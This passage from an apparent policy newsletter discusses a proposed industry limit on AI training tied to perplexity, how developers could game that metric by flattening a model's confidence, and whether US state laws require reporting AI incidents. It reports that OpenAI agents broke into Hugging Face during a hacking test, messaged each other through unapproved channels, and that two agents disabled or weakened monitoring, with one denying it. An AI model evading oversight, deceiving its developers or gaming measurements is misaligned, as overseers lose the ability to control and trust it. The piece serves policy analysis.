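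GPT-4's score differs by seven percentage points from that of a model that surprised professional mathematicians. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear next. The score can therefore show that a model is going beyond what developers have seen before, but not whether it is dangerous or how.

He wants a limit now because he expects the monitoring of models' written reasoning to become less reliable as models improve. AI could also help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. Under his proposal, developers would stop at the first limit until they had, for example, a replacement for monitoring written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit and what they had to achieve before crossing it.

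Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, which show competitors how far its pretraining has advanced. Microsoft quickly published its own score.

### Would a perplexity limit work?

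Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 36%. The log-perplexity is about 1.02 if the first model treats the word as one token, but only 0.51 if the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 60%. The second model looks far more advanced, so a common limit would stop its training much earlier.

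This mistake would be convenient for OpenAI, and Davidmanheim thinks a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to point it out. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a detailed proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which would give the two models in the example the same score. The models would also have to be tested on the same documents, because computer code is easier to predict than poetry. Microsoft's score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same documents and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Radiologists had a similar problem with competing units for measuring X-rays until they adopted the röntgen.

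Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on how confident a model is. A developer could alter a model that gives the right token 80% and the runner-up 10% so that it gives them 40% and 30%. The model would still choose the right token, but its log-perplexity would rise from 0.22 to 0.92, so it would seem to be well within the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could easily worsen the score while hardly reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to distort. An inspector with access to the model could probably detect a crude trick like the one above, which is another reason a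 shared limit would need inspectors.

The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers can then greatly improve a model by training it to reason, use tools and complete tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. It would also not have prevented the training that rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating before the Hugging Face break-in.

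Pachocki's wording allows for this, since he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that developers use, or make them wait before deploying a new model. He argues that if companies merely avoid building a model above the limit, they will keep discovering better methods, and anyone who steals those methods could overtake them.

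Anthropic had not published comparable scores when thezvi wrote, possibly in part for legal reasons. The company had recently sold shares to the public, and its communications were restricted until 14 December. Publishing an important figure that was missing from the sale documents could also lead investors to sue. Those documents say that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so his support for a common limit is not a promise to investors that Anthropic will slow down.

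### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain why the Hugging Face break-in may not qualify as one.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

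OpenAI's agents got around their controls, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide it. One could also say that the agents used every available means to finish a task. OpenAI later reported that agents had left each other messages through unapproved channels and that some had recognised the attack as unauthorised, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. The break-in happened during a test of hacking skill in a closed environment, which OpenAI had not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. This part of the definition is therefore arguably met.

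The catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish. A prosecutor would have to connect stolen passwords to mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. An agent that can break into Hugging Face might be able to do worse elsewhere, but almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes worse things possible, so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

The episode in early October, when two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary programming work, seems to fit the definition better. One agent denied what it had done, which looks like deception, and nobody had set up a test to provoke it. Although no outsider was harmed, the case for a mandatory report is stronger than for the break-in that alarmed the public. To qualify, the episode would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

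Even when a report is compulsory, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is broader than the state laws in one respect, because signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one was injured. It is less certain whether this covers an unreleased research model, because the Act mainly regulates models on the European market.

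Arnold and Llerena want the states to lower the reporting threshold and require reports on unexpected dangerous abilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. To keep the cost down, they would let companies report most incidents periodically and combine some of them anonymously. They also warn that if a rule ties reporting to a risk assessment without saying what the assessment must contain, a company could avoid reporting by assessing less. They think governments should share what they learn, which some state laws restrict, because a federal security official may be better placed to act on a report than the state office that received it.

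In an open letter in October, a group of scientists asked for common containment standards and a register of AI failures. Microbiologists got roughly the same things from the biosafety manual and the surveys of laboratory infections. A register needs to include small cases as well as disasters, but one that used the states' definition would leave out most of the incidents of 2026, perhaps including the one at Hugging Face.
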